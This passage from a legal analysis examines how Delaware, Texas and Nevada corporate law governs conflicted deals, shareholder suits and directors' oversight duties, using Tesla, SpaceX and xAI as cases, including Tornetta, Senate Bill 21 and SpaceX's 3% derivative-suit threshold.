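In response, companies began to use special committees. In *Lynch*, a committee negotiated with Alcatel over a buyout, but Alcatel threatened to make a lower offer directly to shareholders if the committee refused $15.50 a share. The court ruled that if a proper committee or a majority of the minority shareholders approved a deal, a shareholder who sued would have to prove that it was unfair. The burden of proving fairness stayed with Alcatel because its threat had left the committee unable to refuse. Alcatel later proved that the price was fair.

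Controllers first gained a way to avoid fairness review altogether in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). Ronald Perelman's company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest. It promised at the start not to proceed without approval from both a special committee and a majority of the minority. The committee negotiated the price up from $24 to $25 a share, and holders of about 65% of the minority's shares then approved the deal. The Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule instead of fairness review. A committee can bargain on behalf of thousands of scattered shareholders, who cannot do so themselves but can reject the deal if the committee has been too weak.

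*Match Group* (2024) extended this approach beyond buyouts. The media company IAC controlled Match, which owns dating apps, and separated from it on terms that shareholders thought favoured IAC. The deal had both protections, but one of the three committee members was a former IAC executive. The Supreme Court held that every committee member had to be independent, and that any deal giving a controller a special benefit needed both protections to earn business judgment review. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the concern this ruling caused among companies, many of which had assumed that one protection was enough for smaller deals.

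### SolarCity and control with 22% of the votes

In 2016, Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity for about $2.6 billion in stock. Musk owned about 22% of each company, two of his cousins ran SolarCity, and SolarCity was running out of cash. Tesla did not appoint a special committee.

When shareholders sued, Musk argued that someone with 22% of the votes could not be a controller. In 2018 the judge, Joseph Slights, refused to dismiss the case. He pointed to Musk's dominant position at Tesla, other directors' ties to him, his repeated efforts to interest the board in SolarCity, and rules that let a minority holder block some changes to Tesla's bylaws.

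Incomplete turnout also increases the voting power of Musk's 22% stake. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, a proposal needs just over 40% of all shares to pass. Musk would need about 18% more from the 58% that other people cast, or roughly three in ten of their votes, so his opponents would need about seven in ten. McCormick, using slightly different assumptions about turnout, calculated that opponents would need 71% of the unaffiliated shares, and more than 93% to pass a bylaw change that required a supermajority.

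Slights had only decided that the shareholders might be able to prove control. The other directors then settled for $60 million, which insurers paid. Musk alone went to trial, facing a claim of as much as $13 billion.

In 2022 Slights ruled for Musk. The judge assumed that Musk was Tesla's controlling shareholder, applied the entire fairness standard and found that the purchase of SolarCity met it. Musk had involved himself more than a conflicted director should, including by talking to Tesla's bankers. But the board had turned down his early proposals, hired the investment bank Evercore and lowered Tesla's offer after Evercore discovered how little cash SolarCity had. Robyn Denholm, a director with no stake in SolarCity, led much of this work. Tesla's other shareholders also approved the purchase by a wide margin.

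The plaintiffs' expert testified that SolarCity was worth nothing. Slights did not believe this, because investors were still paying for SolarCity's shares and the company had valuable long-term contracts with its customers. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2023. Neither court ruled on whether Musk had controlled Tesla, because he won even under the strictest test.

### The ruling on Musk's pay

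Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Musk's pay plan in June 2018. The plan let him earn options on 12% of the company in twelve steps. Each step required Tesla's market value to rise by $50 billion and the company to meet a revenue or profit target. The options could be worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies.

Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, ruled in January 2024 that Musk had controlled Tesla at least for the purposes of this deal. He held 21.9% of the votes and was founder, chief executive and chair. He had stopped Tesla from accepting Bitcoin after the board approved the practice. After buying Twitter, he had asked roughly 50 Tesla engineers to help him assess Twitter's staff, and no director challenged him.

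The directors who were supposed to bargain with Musk also had close ties to him. Antonio Gracias, whose firm now leases computing equipment to xAI, had interests worth more than $1 billion in companies that Musk controlled, and their families took holidays together. James Murdoch was also an old friend. McCormick did not think Denholm's background alone compromised her, but found that she had acted as if beholden to Musk in this negotiation. Two judges thus took very different views of Denholm's conduct in two deals less than two years apart.

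The board hardly negotiated with Musk. He proposed the size of the plan, and the board considered no other figure until he lowered it himself, which he described as "me negotiating against myself". He set or changed the timetable or terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan. His former divorce lawyer, by then Tesla's general counsel, carried messages between him and the committee.

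Tesla's minority shareholders had voted to approve the plan. An informed vote would have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta, but McCormick held that this vote was uninformed because Tesla had wrongly told shareholders that its key directors were independent. She therefore left the burden with the defendants.

The defendants argued that the price was excellent because Musk would get about 6% more of Tesla only if the company's value rose by $600 billion. McCormick replied that he already had a reason to raise Tesla's value, since his existing stake would gain more than $10 billion from each $50 billion increase. The board had never asked whether it needed to pay him so much to stay, and the plan did not require him to spend any particular amount of time at Tesla. She ordered rescission, which cancels a deal and puts both sides back where they started.

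### What the Delaware Supreme Court changed

Tesla's shareholders approved the same plan again in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her ruling because the defendants had raised the second vote as a defence only after the trial. They appealed, and on 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court gave Musk his options back.

According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the justices could have reversed by rejecting the finding that Musk was a controller, accepting the second shareholder vote, or ruling only that McCormick had chosen the wrong remedy. They took the last and narrowest course. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes their explanation that they had "varying views on the liability determination".

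The Supreme Court objected that rescission could not put both sides back where they started, because Musk had already done six years' work and cancelling the options would leave him unpaid for it. McCormick had thought the growth in the value of his existing shares was enough reward. She had expected the defendants to propose a smaller remedy if they wanted one. The Supreme Court put that burden on Tornetta, who had asked only for rescission and had offered no evidence for any other amount.

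The court therefore awarded Tornetta $1, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). His lawyers received $54.5 million instead of $345 million because, the court reasoned, the case had still benefited Tesla's shareholders. The litigation had taken seven and a half years. Delaware's highest court did not decide whether McCormick's findings on control and unfairness were correct, so it has never ruled that Musk controlled Tesla.

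### Senate Bill 21

By then the Delaware General Assembly had changed the law for later cases with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 21, which became law on 25 March 2025. Several large companies had left Delaware for Nevada or Texas after the pay ruling, and Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, attribute the statute largely to the concerns that the ruling raised.

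**Definition of a controller.** A shareholder now counts as a controller by holding a majority of the votes, having the right to choose most of the board, or holding at least a third of the votes along with managerial authority. Alcatel and Perelman would have met the one-third threshold with their 43% stakes, while Musk's stake in Tesla would have fallen well short. People who act together under an agreement can count as a control group.

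The floor makes some sense as a measure of voting power. With 80% turnout, someone who holds a third of the shares needs only about one in seven of the other votes cast to win, compared with three in ten for Musk. But the definition leaves out people who dominate a board through reputation, friendship and money, which were McCormick's main grounds for treating Musk as a controller.

A controller can now protect most deals with either a committee or a vote of disinterested shareholders. The committee must have authority to negotiate and to refuse, and at least two members, each of whom the board has judged disinterested. Its members must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If the controller uses a vote instead, the deal must depend on approval by a majority of the votes those shareholders cast. Without either protection, the controller can still defend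 the deal by proving that it was fair.

A controller who buys out the other shareholders in a **going-private deal** still needs both protections. At a private company, this term covers deals that cancel or convert nearly all the other shareholders' shares but leave the controller's in place.

| Protection used | Ordinary deal under *Match* | Ordinary deal since Senate Bill 21 | Going-private deal since Senate Bill 21 |
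|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defendants must prove fairness | Defendants must prove fairness | Defendants must prove fairness |
| A committee or a minority vote | The shareholder must prove unfairness | The court cannot award damages or block the deal | The court can still review fairness |
| Both | Business judgment rule | The court cannot award damages or block the deal | The court cannot award damages or block the deal |

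If the board of a listed company has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, a court must presume that the director is disinterested. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about the director's interests or relationships. Nomination or election by the controller is not enough by itself. *Match* required every committee member to be independent in fact, but under the statute a deal can survive if one member turns out to be compromised, as long as most of the disinterested members approved it.

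Shareholders can still seek damages from a controller for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal benefits, but no longer for carelessness alone. Courts can also still stop a deal that breaks the company's charter or bylaws, even if a committee approved it. This could matter for AI safety, because a friendly committee could not waive a safety requirement written into the charter.

The statute applies to past deals as well as future ones, except where a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025. It also narrows shareholders' access to company records, which they often need to find out whether a committee did its job.

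### *Rutledge* and the dispute over the statute

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, soon challenged Senate Bill 21. Clearway had bought an asset connected to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million, and Rutledge alleged that it had paid too much. His lawyers, one of whom, Gregory Varallo, had also represented Tornetta, took the dispute to the Delaware Supreme Court (Varallo, Blumberg and Meyer 2025, *Appellant's Opening Brief*). The State of Delaware (2025) intervened through its governor, Matt Meyer, to defend the law.

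Rutledge made two constitutional arguments. First, he argued that the legislature could not forbid the Court of Chancery to grant a remedy, because Delaware's constitution protects the court's traditional power to do justice between parties. Second, he argued that because the deal had closed before the law changed, his claim was a form of property, which the legislature had taken from him.

On 27 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. On judicial power, it reasoned that Chancery still hears these cases and decides whether a company has met the statute's conditions. The legislature had often changed the rules that judges apply, for instance by letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Bell and colleagues note that Rutledge's theory would have put those older laws in doubt too.

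On the property question, the court held that Rutledge could still sue, though under different rules. He had filed his case after the law changed and had merely expected the old law to continue. Even if he had lost a property right, the court added, the legislature had acted for a legitimate purpose.

The judges also discussed the new definition of a controller. Some lawyers had argued that it applied only to the safe harbors, so a shareholder could still use the older, looser test to challenge a deal that had gone through neither a committee nor a vote. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) interprets the opinion as suggesting that the new definition replaces the old test entirely, but the court did not have to decide the question.

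Supporters of the statute say it makes the law more predictable. Under *Match*, even a modest contract with a controller could lead to years of litigation unless the company held a shareholder vote on it. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state, reports that officials and businesses also wanted to keep companies in Delaware and protect the revenue they bring. *Tornetta* helps the supporters' argument because the case ended with $54.5 million for lawyers and $1 in damages.

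Opponents called the Section 144 amendments the "billionaires' bill". Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that critics considered them unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. The reasoning in *M&F Worldwide* still seems a good argument against letting controllers choose only one protection. They will usually prefer a committee, whose members may owe them their seats, to a vote by independent shareholders. *Rutledge* does not answer this objection, because the court was deciding whether the legislature had the power to pass the law.

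### Tesla's investment in xAI under the old and new rules

Tesla reincorporated in Texas in June 2024, so Delaware law did not govern its $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026. The investment still illustrates how much the Delaware statute changed if we suppose that Tesla had stayed.

Under the old law, a shareholder would have tried to prove that Musk controlled this particular purchase. Musk's 20% stake and his position at Tesla would have helped, but the shareholder would also have needed evidence about how he and the directors behaved. His conflict of interest was obvious because he controlled the company receiving the money.

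If the judge found control, the court would apply entire fairness rather than business judgment review, because no binding vote of minority shareholders had approved the deal. The audit committee's approval might have shifted the burden of proof, but Murdoch and Denholm both sat on that committee, and McCormick had found in 2024 that neither was independent of Musk with respect to his pay. The defendants would therefore probably have to prove that the deal was fair.

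They would have had a good case that the price was fair, since outside investors bought into the same funding round. The process would have been harder to defend, because the board went ahead after shareholders had failed to approve the idea. As in *SolarCity*, a fair price might have been enough to outweigh any flaws in the process.

A trial would also have exposed what Tesla's directors knew about xAI, and might have brought safety warnings to light even though the dispute was about money. The *Tornetta* trial produced 1,704 exhibits and testimony from dozens of witnesses. A judge reviewing the xAI deal could have asked whether the committee had considered the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, which was in the news that month and could have affected xAI's value.

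Under the new law, Musk's 20% falls below the one-third floor and he is not a controller. The rules for conflicted directors and officers still apply, because he runs Tesla and had an interest in xAI. Tesla's directors could defend the deal in any of three ways:

- **Approval by disinterested directors.** Most of the disinterested members of the board or a committee must have approved the deal in good faith, knowing the important facts, including Musk's part in arranging it. If most of the whole board had a conflict, a committee would have to do this.
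- **Approval by disinterested shareholders.** The November 2025 vote would probably not qualify, since the proposal probably lost among shareholders other than Musk. But the directors could hold another vote, because shareholders can ratify a deal afterwards.
- **Fairness.** The directors could still prove that the terms were fair to Tesla and its shareholders.

The audit committee's approval would normally be enough. Tesla's board had classified all four members as independent, so the court would presume they were disinterested. Since Musk is not a controller under the statute, the board would only have had to apply the exchange's test of independence from Tesla to get this presumption, without considering the members' independence from Musk.

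A shareholder could cite Murdoch's friendship with Musk to rebut the presumption. That might disqualify Murdoch, but the approval would stand if most of the other members were disinterested and had voted for the deal. The shareholder would then have to show that those members had acted in bad faith, with gross negligence or without important information. A judge would be much more likely to dismiss such a case before anyone had to hand over emails or testify.

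The answer on control would have been different for SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk has far more than a third of SpaceX's votes. If both companies had been in Delaware, he would have been a controller under the law before or after 2025. But the purchase would probably not have counted as a going-private deal, since Musk exchanged his xAI shares along with everyone else. Under *Match*, SpaceX would have needed approval from both a committee and minority shareholders to avoid fairness review. Under the 2025 law, approval from a committee of two disinterested directors could have been enough, even for a $250 billion purchase.

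### Whether xAI belonged to Tesla

Directors and officers must not take a business opportunity that belongs to their company. Charles Guth ran Loft, a chain of candy and soda shops, and bought a large stake in Pepsi-Cola for himself. He used Loft's money, staff and facilities to build up the Pepsi business. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court made him hand his Pepsi shares to Loft.

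To decide whether a director wrongly took a business opportunity from the company, judges consider four factors from *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996): whether the company could afford it, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it or could expect to get it, and whether taking it put the director in conflict with the company. A director who offers the opportunity to the board first usually avoids liability. A company can also give up its claim to certain opportunities in advance, as SpaceX has done in its charter.

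In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They alleged that Musk had founded xAI as a competitor to Tesla's AI business, hired away Tesla's engineers and diverted Nvidia chips that Tesla had reserved. They asked the court to give Tesla his stake in xAI.

Tesla, which Musk had often described as an AI company, could have afforded to start an AI lab in 2023. In January 2024 he wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. The plaintiffs could use this as evidence that he had a choice about where to build them and was using that choice to bargain with Tesla.

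Musk's best answer is that a chatbot is a different business from self-driving cars. He has said that xAI's models are far too large to run on a car's computer. He also said that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Some of the engineers might have left for other labs even if xAI had not existed. A ruling would probably depend on how broadly the court defines Tesla's business, which the four factors do not settle.

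In its autumn 2024 filings, Tesla said the case was still at a preliminary stage and a request to combine it with two other suits was pending. The plaintiffs sued before February 2025, so Senate Bill 21's safe harbors do not cover their claims. Musk's xAI shares have since become SpaceX shares, so if the plaintiffs win, Tesla could receive money or a larger stake in SpaceX, but it would not get control of the lab.

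### Where fairness review stops

If a reckless AI release raised SpaceX's profits, every shareholder would gain in proportion to their stake, as with Sinven's dividends. Delaware's business judgment rule would therefore protect the release, even if Musk had personally ordered it against all advice.

If xAI had rushed the model's release for Tesla's robots, a judge might review the terms of the deal between the two companies. But if Tesla had paid a good price, the deal could be entirely fair even if the model was dangerous. The danger would matter to the court only to the extent that it reduced SpaceX's value, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

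## What changes when the companies are incorporated in Texas or Nevada

Delaware law no longer governs any of the companies through which Musk funds and runs xAI. He founded xAI as a Nevada company in 2023, and in 2024 SpaceX and Tesla moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Texas and Nevada law make it harder than Delaware law does for shareholders to win a case over a conflicted deal. Texas also lets companies stop most shareholders from bringing such a case.

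### Whose law governed each deal

A company's state of incorporation determines the duties its directors owe, so a deal between a Texas company and a Nevada company falls under two sets of rules. Tesla's shareholders approved its move from Delaware to Texas on 13 June 2024. Tesla has conceded that Delaware law still applies to what its directors did before that day, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

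| Date | Deal or dispute | Law on the directors' duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2018 | Tesla buys SolarCity and approves Musk's pay plan | Delaware |
| 2023 to June 2024 | Musk founds xAI and, shareholders allege, diverts Tesla's staff and chips to it | Delaware for Tesla |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X | Nevada for xAI |
| July 2025 | SpaceX agrees to invest in xAI | Texas for SpaceX, Nevada for xAI |
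| January 2026 | Tesla agrees to invest in xAI | Texas for Tesla, Nevada for xAI |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Texas for SpaceX, Nevada for xAI |
| October to December 2026 | Tesla and SpaceX discuss a merger | Texas for both |

Two more Nevada companies, both with Musk as majority shareholder, were formed on 21 January 2026 to carry out SpaceX's purchase of xAI. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance, suggested that sending key approvals through them could bring more of the deal under Nevada law. SpaceX's own directors would still have owed their duties under Texas law.

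The blog also pointed out that the deal closed while both companies were private, which delayed most outside scrutiny until SpaceX went public. By then SpaceX had written bylaws that block most shareholder lawsuits.

### xAI as a benefit corporation

xAI started in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

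xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. It made no announcement. The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it the following year, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. xAI therefore launched Grok 4 and its image editor with no such commitment in its charter.

An annual report could have given outsiders an account of how xAI weighed safety against speed. But benefit status is a weak check on a founder who has enough votes to end it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

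### How Texas protects directors

Texas strengthened its protection for directors in 2025 with a law called Senate Bill 29. SpaceX summarised the main rule, section 21.419 of the state's business code, for its investors. Courts presume that a director or officer acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. To win, a shareholder must:

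1. disprove at least one of those presumptions;
2. prove that the director or officer breached a duty;
3. prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers, or a knowing violation of law.

Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. In Texas, directors are liable for a disloyal act only if it also meets the third condition. SpaceX's charter leaves directors liable for disloyalty, but a shareholder suing them would still have to meet the Texas statute's conditions.

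Section 21.418 applies the same test to conflicts of interest. A director or officer of a listed company is not liable over a contract merely because he had a personal interest in it. A Texas director gets this protection automatically once the company lists, whereas a Delaware controller must use a committee or a shareholder vote to get protection.

Tesla was already listed when it invested in xAI, so section 21.419 protected its directors. SpaceX bought xAI four months before listing. Unlisted companies can opt in to the section, but it is unclear whether SpaceX had done so by the time of the purchase.

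### The 3% rule

A Texas company can set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% of its stock for bringing a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX set its minimum at 3%. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* calculated that 3% of SpaceX cost roughly $53 billion at the offering price, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. (Deminor funds lawsuits, so it has an interest in the subject.) SpaceX's value reached $2.1 trillion on the first day of trading (Fortune, 2026), which raised the cost to $63 billion. Lower published figures, such as Tully's $45 billion, come from earlier valuations.

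Tully concluded that only Musk was likely to own enough stock to bring such a suit, and he is the person it would normally target. The three public pension officials who objected to SpaceX's terms oversee a little over $1 trillion combined, so they would have to put about 5% of that into SpaceX to reach $53 billion.

The 3% threshold survived its first court test in March 2026. Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares. In April 2025 he formally complained to the board about one of its decisions, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). Southwest adopted the threshold before he sued, and federal judge Ed Kinkeade permanently dismissed the suit. Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* explains that a suit begins only when it is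 filed in court, so his earlier letter did not exempt him from the threshold. Kinkeade also rejected the argument that the threshold was unreasonable.

Christopher Babcock, a Foley & Lardner lawyer who helped draft the law, said the case "validates the constitutionality of SB 29" in the firm's *Christopher Babcock Examines Key Win for Boards*. But the share count in Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) shows that Gusinsky owned too little of Southwest to meet almost any ownership minimum. A pension fund with billions of dollars invested might have a better argument that 3% is unreasonable.

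### Courts, arbitration and class actions

SpaceX's bylaws send nearly every dispute between shareholders and the company or its leaders to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the shareholder must go to private arbitration in Houston. The case can go to the federal court in Houston only if a court rules that the arbitration requirement is unenforceable, and the local state courts are the last option.

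Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explained in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) how the bylaws can send securities fraud claims to arbitration. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against misleading investors, so a federal court cannot transfer such a claim to a Texas state court. When it refuses to do so, the bylaws require arbitration. Claims about the share offering itself and claims under state law can stay in the Business Court.

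Shareholders also give up jury trials, and they cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX agrees. Most companies' bans on class actions apply only in arbitration, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026), SpaceX's appears to apply in every court as well.

These terms could keep safety information from the public. Suppose SpaceX told investors that it tested whether each Grok model could help people make biological weapons, and this turned out to be false. A shareholder who lost $2,000 when the share price fell would have a fraud claim but would have to pursue it alone before an arbitrator, and few lawyers would take a case over that sum. If the shareholder did so and later asked a court to enforce or overturn the award, both sides would have to file their papers under seal as far as the law allows. In an ordinary class action, thousands of investors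 could share the cost, and much of the evidence might become public.

SpaceX could adopt these terms because the SEC changed its position in September 2025, concluding that mandatory arbitration does not conflict with federal securities law, as The National Law Review reports. It is less clear whether a Delaware company could do the same. In 2025 Delaware added a section to its code on where shareholders can bring claims that do not concern a company's internal affairs. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the section does not address arbitration on its face.

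SpaceX's bylaws let a court overturn an arbitration award for a legal error or a clearly wrong finding of fact, so a class-action lawyer went too far in telling Tully that the company's arbitration eliminates appeals. Manesh's narrower concern is that federal arbitration law does not allow such broad review, while Texas law does, and no one knows which a court would apply.

### Shareholder proposals

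Shareholders who cannot sue may still want to put a proposal to a vote, such as one asking SpaceX to publish Grok's safety tests. SpaceX has adopted a Texas rule that limits who can do this. A proposer must own at least $1 million worth or 3% of the voting shares, must have held them for six months before the meeting, and must solicit support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The rule does not cover director nominations.

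At the offering price, $1 million bought about 7,400 shares. Most pension funds can afford that, so the rule mainly excludes small investors. Musk has about 82% of the votes, so nobody can solicit holders of 67% of the votes without including him, and he can defeat any proposal he dislikes. A vote could still show what other investors think.

Shareholders need at least 50% of the voting shares to call a special meeting. Musk holds about 46%, so calling one without him would require nearly all the remaining shares.

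### The waiver of business opportunities

SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities, similar to the Pepsi stake in *Guth v. Loft*. The waiver covers opportunities that come to directors, board observers and their affiliates. SpaceX must also indemnify these people against claims that they breached a duty by taking an opportunity elsewhere.

The main exception is an opportunity that reaches a director or officer "expressly and solely" because of his role at SpaceX. If a power company offers Musk a site for a data centre only in his role as SpaceX's chief executive, the opportunity belongs to SpaceX, but if it approaches him as a well-known investor with several companies, he could probably take the site to Tesla or a new business.

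He might even be able to start another AI lab outside SpaceX. Any safety rules SpaceX's board had adopted for xAI would not apply there, and SpaceX's shareholders would have little basis for claiming that the new lab should belong to SpaceX. They could still object if he used SpaceX's money or staff to build it, because the waiver covers business opportunities, not company property.

### Tesla's terms and the suits over xAI

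Tesla's bylaws also send derivative suits to the Texas Business Court, with federal court in Austin and then the local state courts as fallbacks. Tesla's board adopted the 3% threshold in May 2025. After its shares fell in December 2026, Tesla was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so a 3% stake was worth about $42 billion.

The forum bylaw has already ended three lawsuits in Delaware, including the Cleveland Bakers pension fund's claim that Musk should have built xAI inside Tesla. Rhode Island's public pension fund made a similar claim, and a third suit accused Musk of insider trading. All three plaintiffs sued after Tesla announced its plan to move but before shareholders approved it. Cleveland Bakers filed only hours before the vote.

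On 13 April 2026 the Delaware judge Bonnie David dismissed all three cases without deciding whether Musk had done anything wrong. She reasoned that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, because they know that a company can change its bylaws. Tesla had also announced the new bylaw before anyone sued, and it took effect before the cases had made any real progress. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled shareholders about the move. David replied that this was an objection to the move itself, and that the plaintiffs had not accused Tesla of misleading shareholders about where they would have to sue (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"*, 2026).

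The investors appealed a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If they lose, they can file a new complaint in Texas, where a judge would apply Delaware law to Musk's conduct before the move. But the new complaint might have to meet the 3% threshold, which could depend on whether the court treats the threshold as Texas procedure or as part of the shareholders' rights under Delaware law. If it is procedure, the pension funds could lose a claim about events in 2023 because of a bylaw Tesla adopted in 2025.

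In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*, the law scholar Jessica Erickson worried that other companies would change their bylaws to get rid of cases shareholders have already filed. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University thought judges have enough discretion to prevent this. David's reasoning gives his view some support, because she relied heavily on the timing and the shareholder vote.

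### Nevada's rule for controllers

Nevada narrowed a controlling shareholder's duties in 2025. According to The D&O Diary, a controller now has essentially one duty, which is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer breach a duty in a way that gives the controller a material benefit other shareholders do not share. If a committee of disinterested directors approves a deal, the court presumes no breach. Directors and officers of Nevada companies are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law.

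The words "undue influence" matter most for a founder like Musk. A Nevada court might well find undue influence in a case like *Kahn v. Lynch*, where Alcatel's representative openly pressed the other directors to give way. The *Tornetta* ruling on Musk's pay relied more on the directors' friendship with him, their admiration for him and how little they bargained. Directors who readily agree with a founder may give him everything he wants without any pressure that a shareholder could prove.

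### One overpayment in three states

Suppose SpaceX pays $10 billion for data centres worth $6 billion, and the seller is a company Musk owns outright. Musk receives the whole $4 billion overpayment through that company and bears 46% of it, or $1.84 billion, through his SpaceX shares. He gains about $2.2 billion, and SpaceX's other shareholders lose the same amount. A pension fund with 0.1% of SpaceX loses $4 million and wants to sue on the company's behalf.

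| | Delaware | Texas, with SpaceX's bylaws | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the fund sue alone? | Yes | No, it needs 3% | Yes |
| What if nobody independent approved the price? | Musk must prove that the deal was fair | The fund must prove a breach involving serious wrongdoing, such as fraud | The fund must prove that Musk used undue influence to cause a breach |
| What if disinterested directors approved it? | The court cannot award damages or block the deal | The fund faces the same test | The court presumes there was no breach |

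The fund has a strong case in Delaware if SpaceX used neither a committee nor a vote of the other shareholders. It could show that similar data centres sell for $6 billion, and Musk would then have to justify the extra $4 billion. But a properly run committee of two disinterested directors could prevent this.

In Texas the fund would first need about 29 other investors of the same size to reach the 3% stake required to sue on the company's behalf. It would also need more than evidence of the market price, because directors can overpay by mistake. It would need something like an email showing that Musk knew the true value and hid it from the board. The fund might try suing him as SpaceX's controlling shareholder, since section 21.419 protects people only for what they do as directors or officers. It would still need the 3% stake to bring that claim for the company.

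The fund could sue on its own in Nevada, but it would need evidence of how Musk treated the directors, such as a threat to replace them unless they approved the price. His private profit of $2.2 billion would satisfy only the rule's material-benefit requirement.

As in Delaware, the fund would have no real complaint in Texas or Nevada if the price were fair, no matter how dangerous a model SpaceX meant to train there.

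### Arguments for and against the limits

The best argument for these rules is that a shareholder with very few shares can impose very large costs on everyone else. Richard Tornetta needed only nine Tesla shares to start a lawsuit that lasted seven and a half years. SpaceX says its terms will help Texas law be applied more consistently. Directors can also take risks more confidently when they know a judge will not later decide the price was wrong.

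Many investors seem willing to accept the trade. Holders of 63% of Tesla's shares voted for the move to Texas. Even if Musk cast 20% of all shares in favour, more than half of the rest supported it. Shareholders of the computer maker Dell have since approved a similar move, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*. SpaceX's new investors had no vote on its terms, but they could read them before buying.

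An alliance of investor and consumer groups called SpaceX's terms "dangerous and unprecedented", according to IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026). The 3% threshold for suing is the hardest to defend. A $1 million minimum, which SpaceX already uses for shareholder proposals, would be enough to stop people with nine shares from suing. The 3% threshold sets the minimum at $53 billion, which also excludes pension funds with a great deal to lose.

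Texas law already protects directors from claims that they were careless or paid too much. The suits that could still succeed mostly allege fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law, so the threshold mainly blocks serious claims.

SpaceX may also find its arbitration terms expensive. A class settlement normally ends the whole class's claims, but an arbitration award binds only the shareholder who brought the case. Lawyers told Law360 (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, 2026) that someone would certainly challenge the terms in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. To limit that number, its bylaws pause all but the first case when shareholders bring more than three similar claims, but the others can still proceed if the first one loses.

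## Whether directors can be held liable for ignoring safety risks

Directors can owe damages for ignoring a serious danger even if none of them profited from it, whereas courts review the fairness of a deal only when someone involved had a conflict of interest. Directors' oversight duty requires them to set up a way of learning about major risks and to respond to warnings. Delaware judges have applied it in cases about contaminated ice cream and aircraft crashes, which makes it the duty in company law closest to AI safety.

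### What shareholders must prove

Directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about lawbreaking inside the company reaches them. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. The Delaware judge William Allen explained the duty in 1996, when he approved a settlement between Caremark's directors and its shareholders.

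In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty:

1. The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting a central risk to the board.
2. They had a system but consciously failed to use it, or ignored the warnings ("red flags") it produced.

Directors who knowingly neglect their job are acting in bad faith, so the court classed both failures as disloyalty, which a company's charter cannot excuse. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million after employees broke an anti-money-laundering law, but its shareholders still lost their case because the board had put a lot of work into compliance.

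### Blue Bell's ice cream

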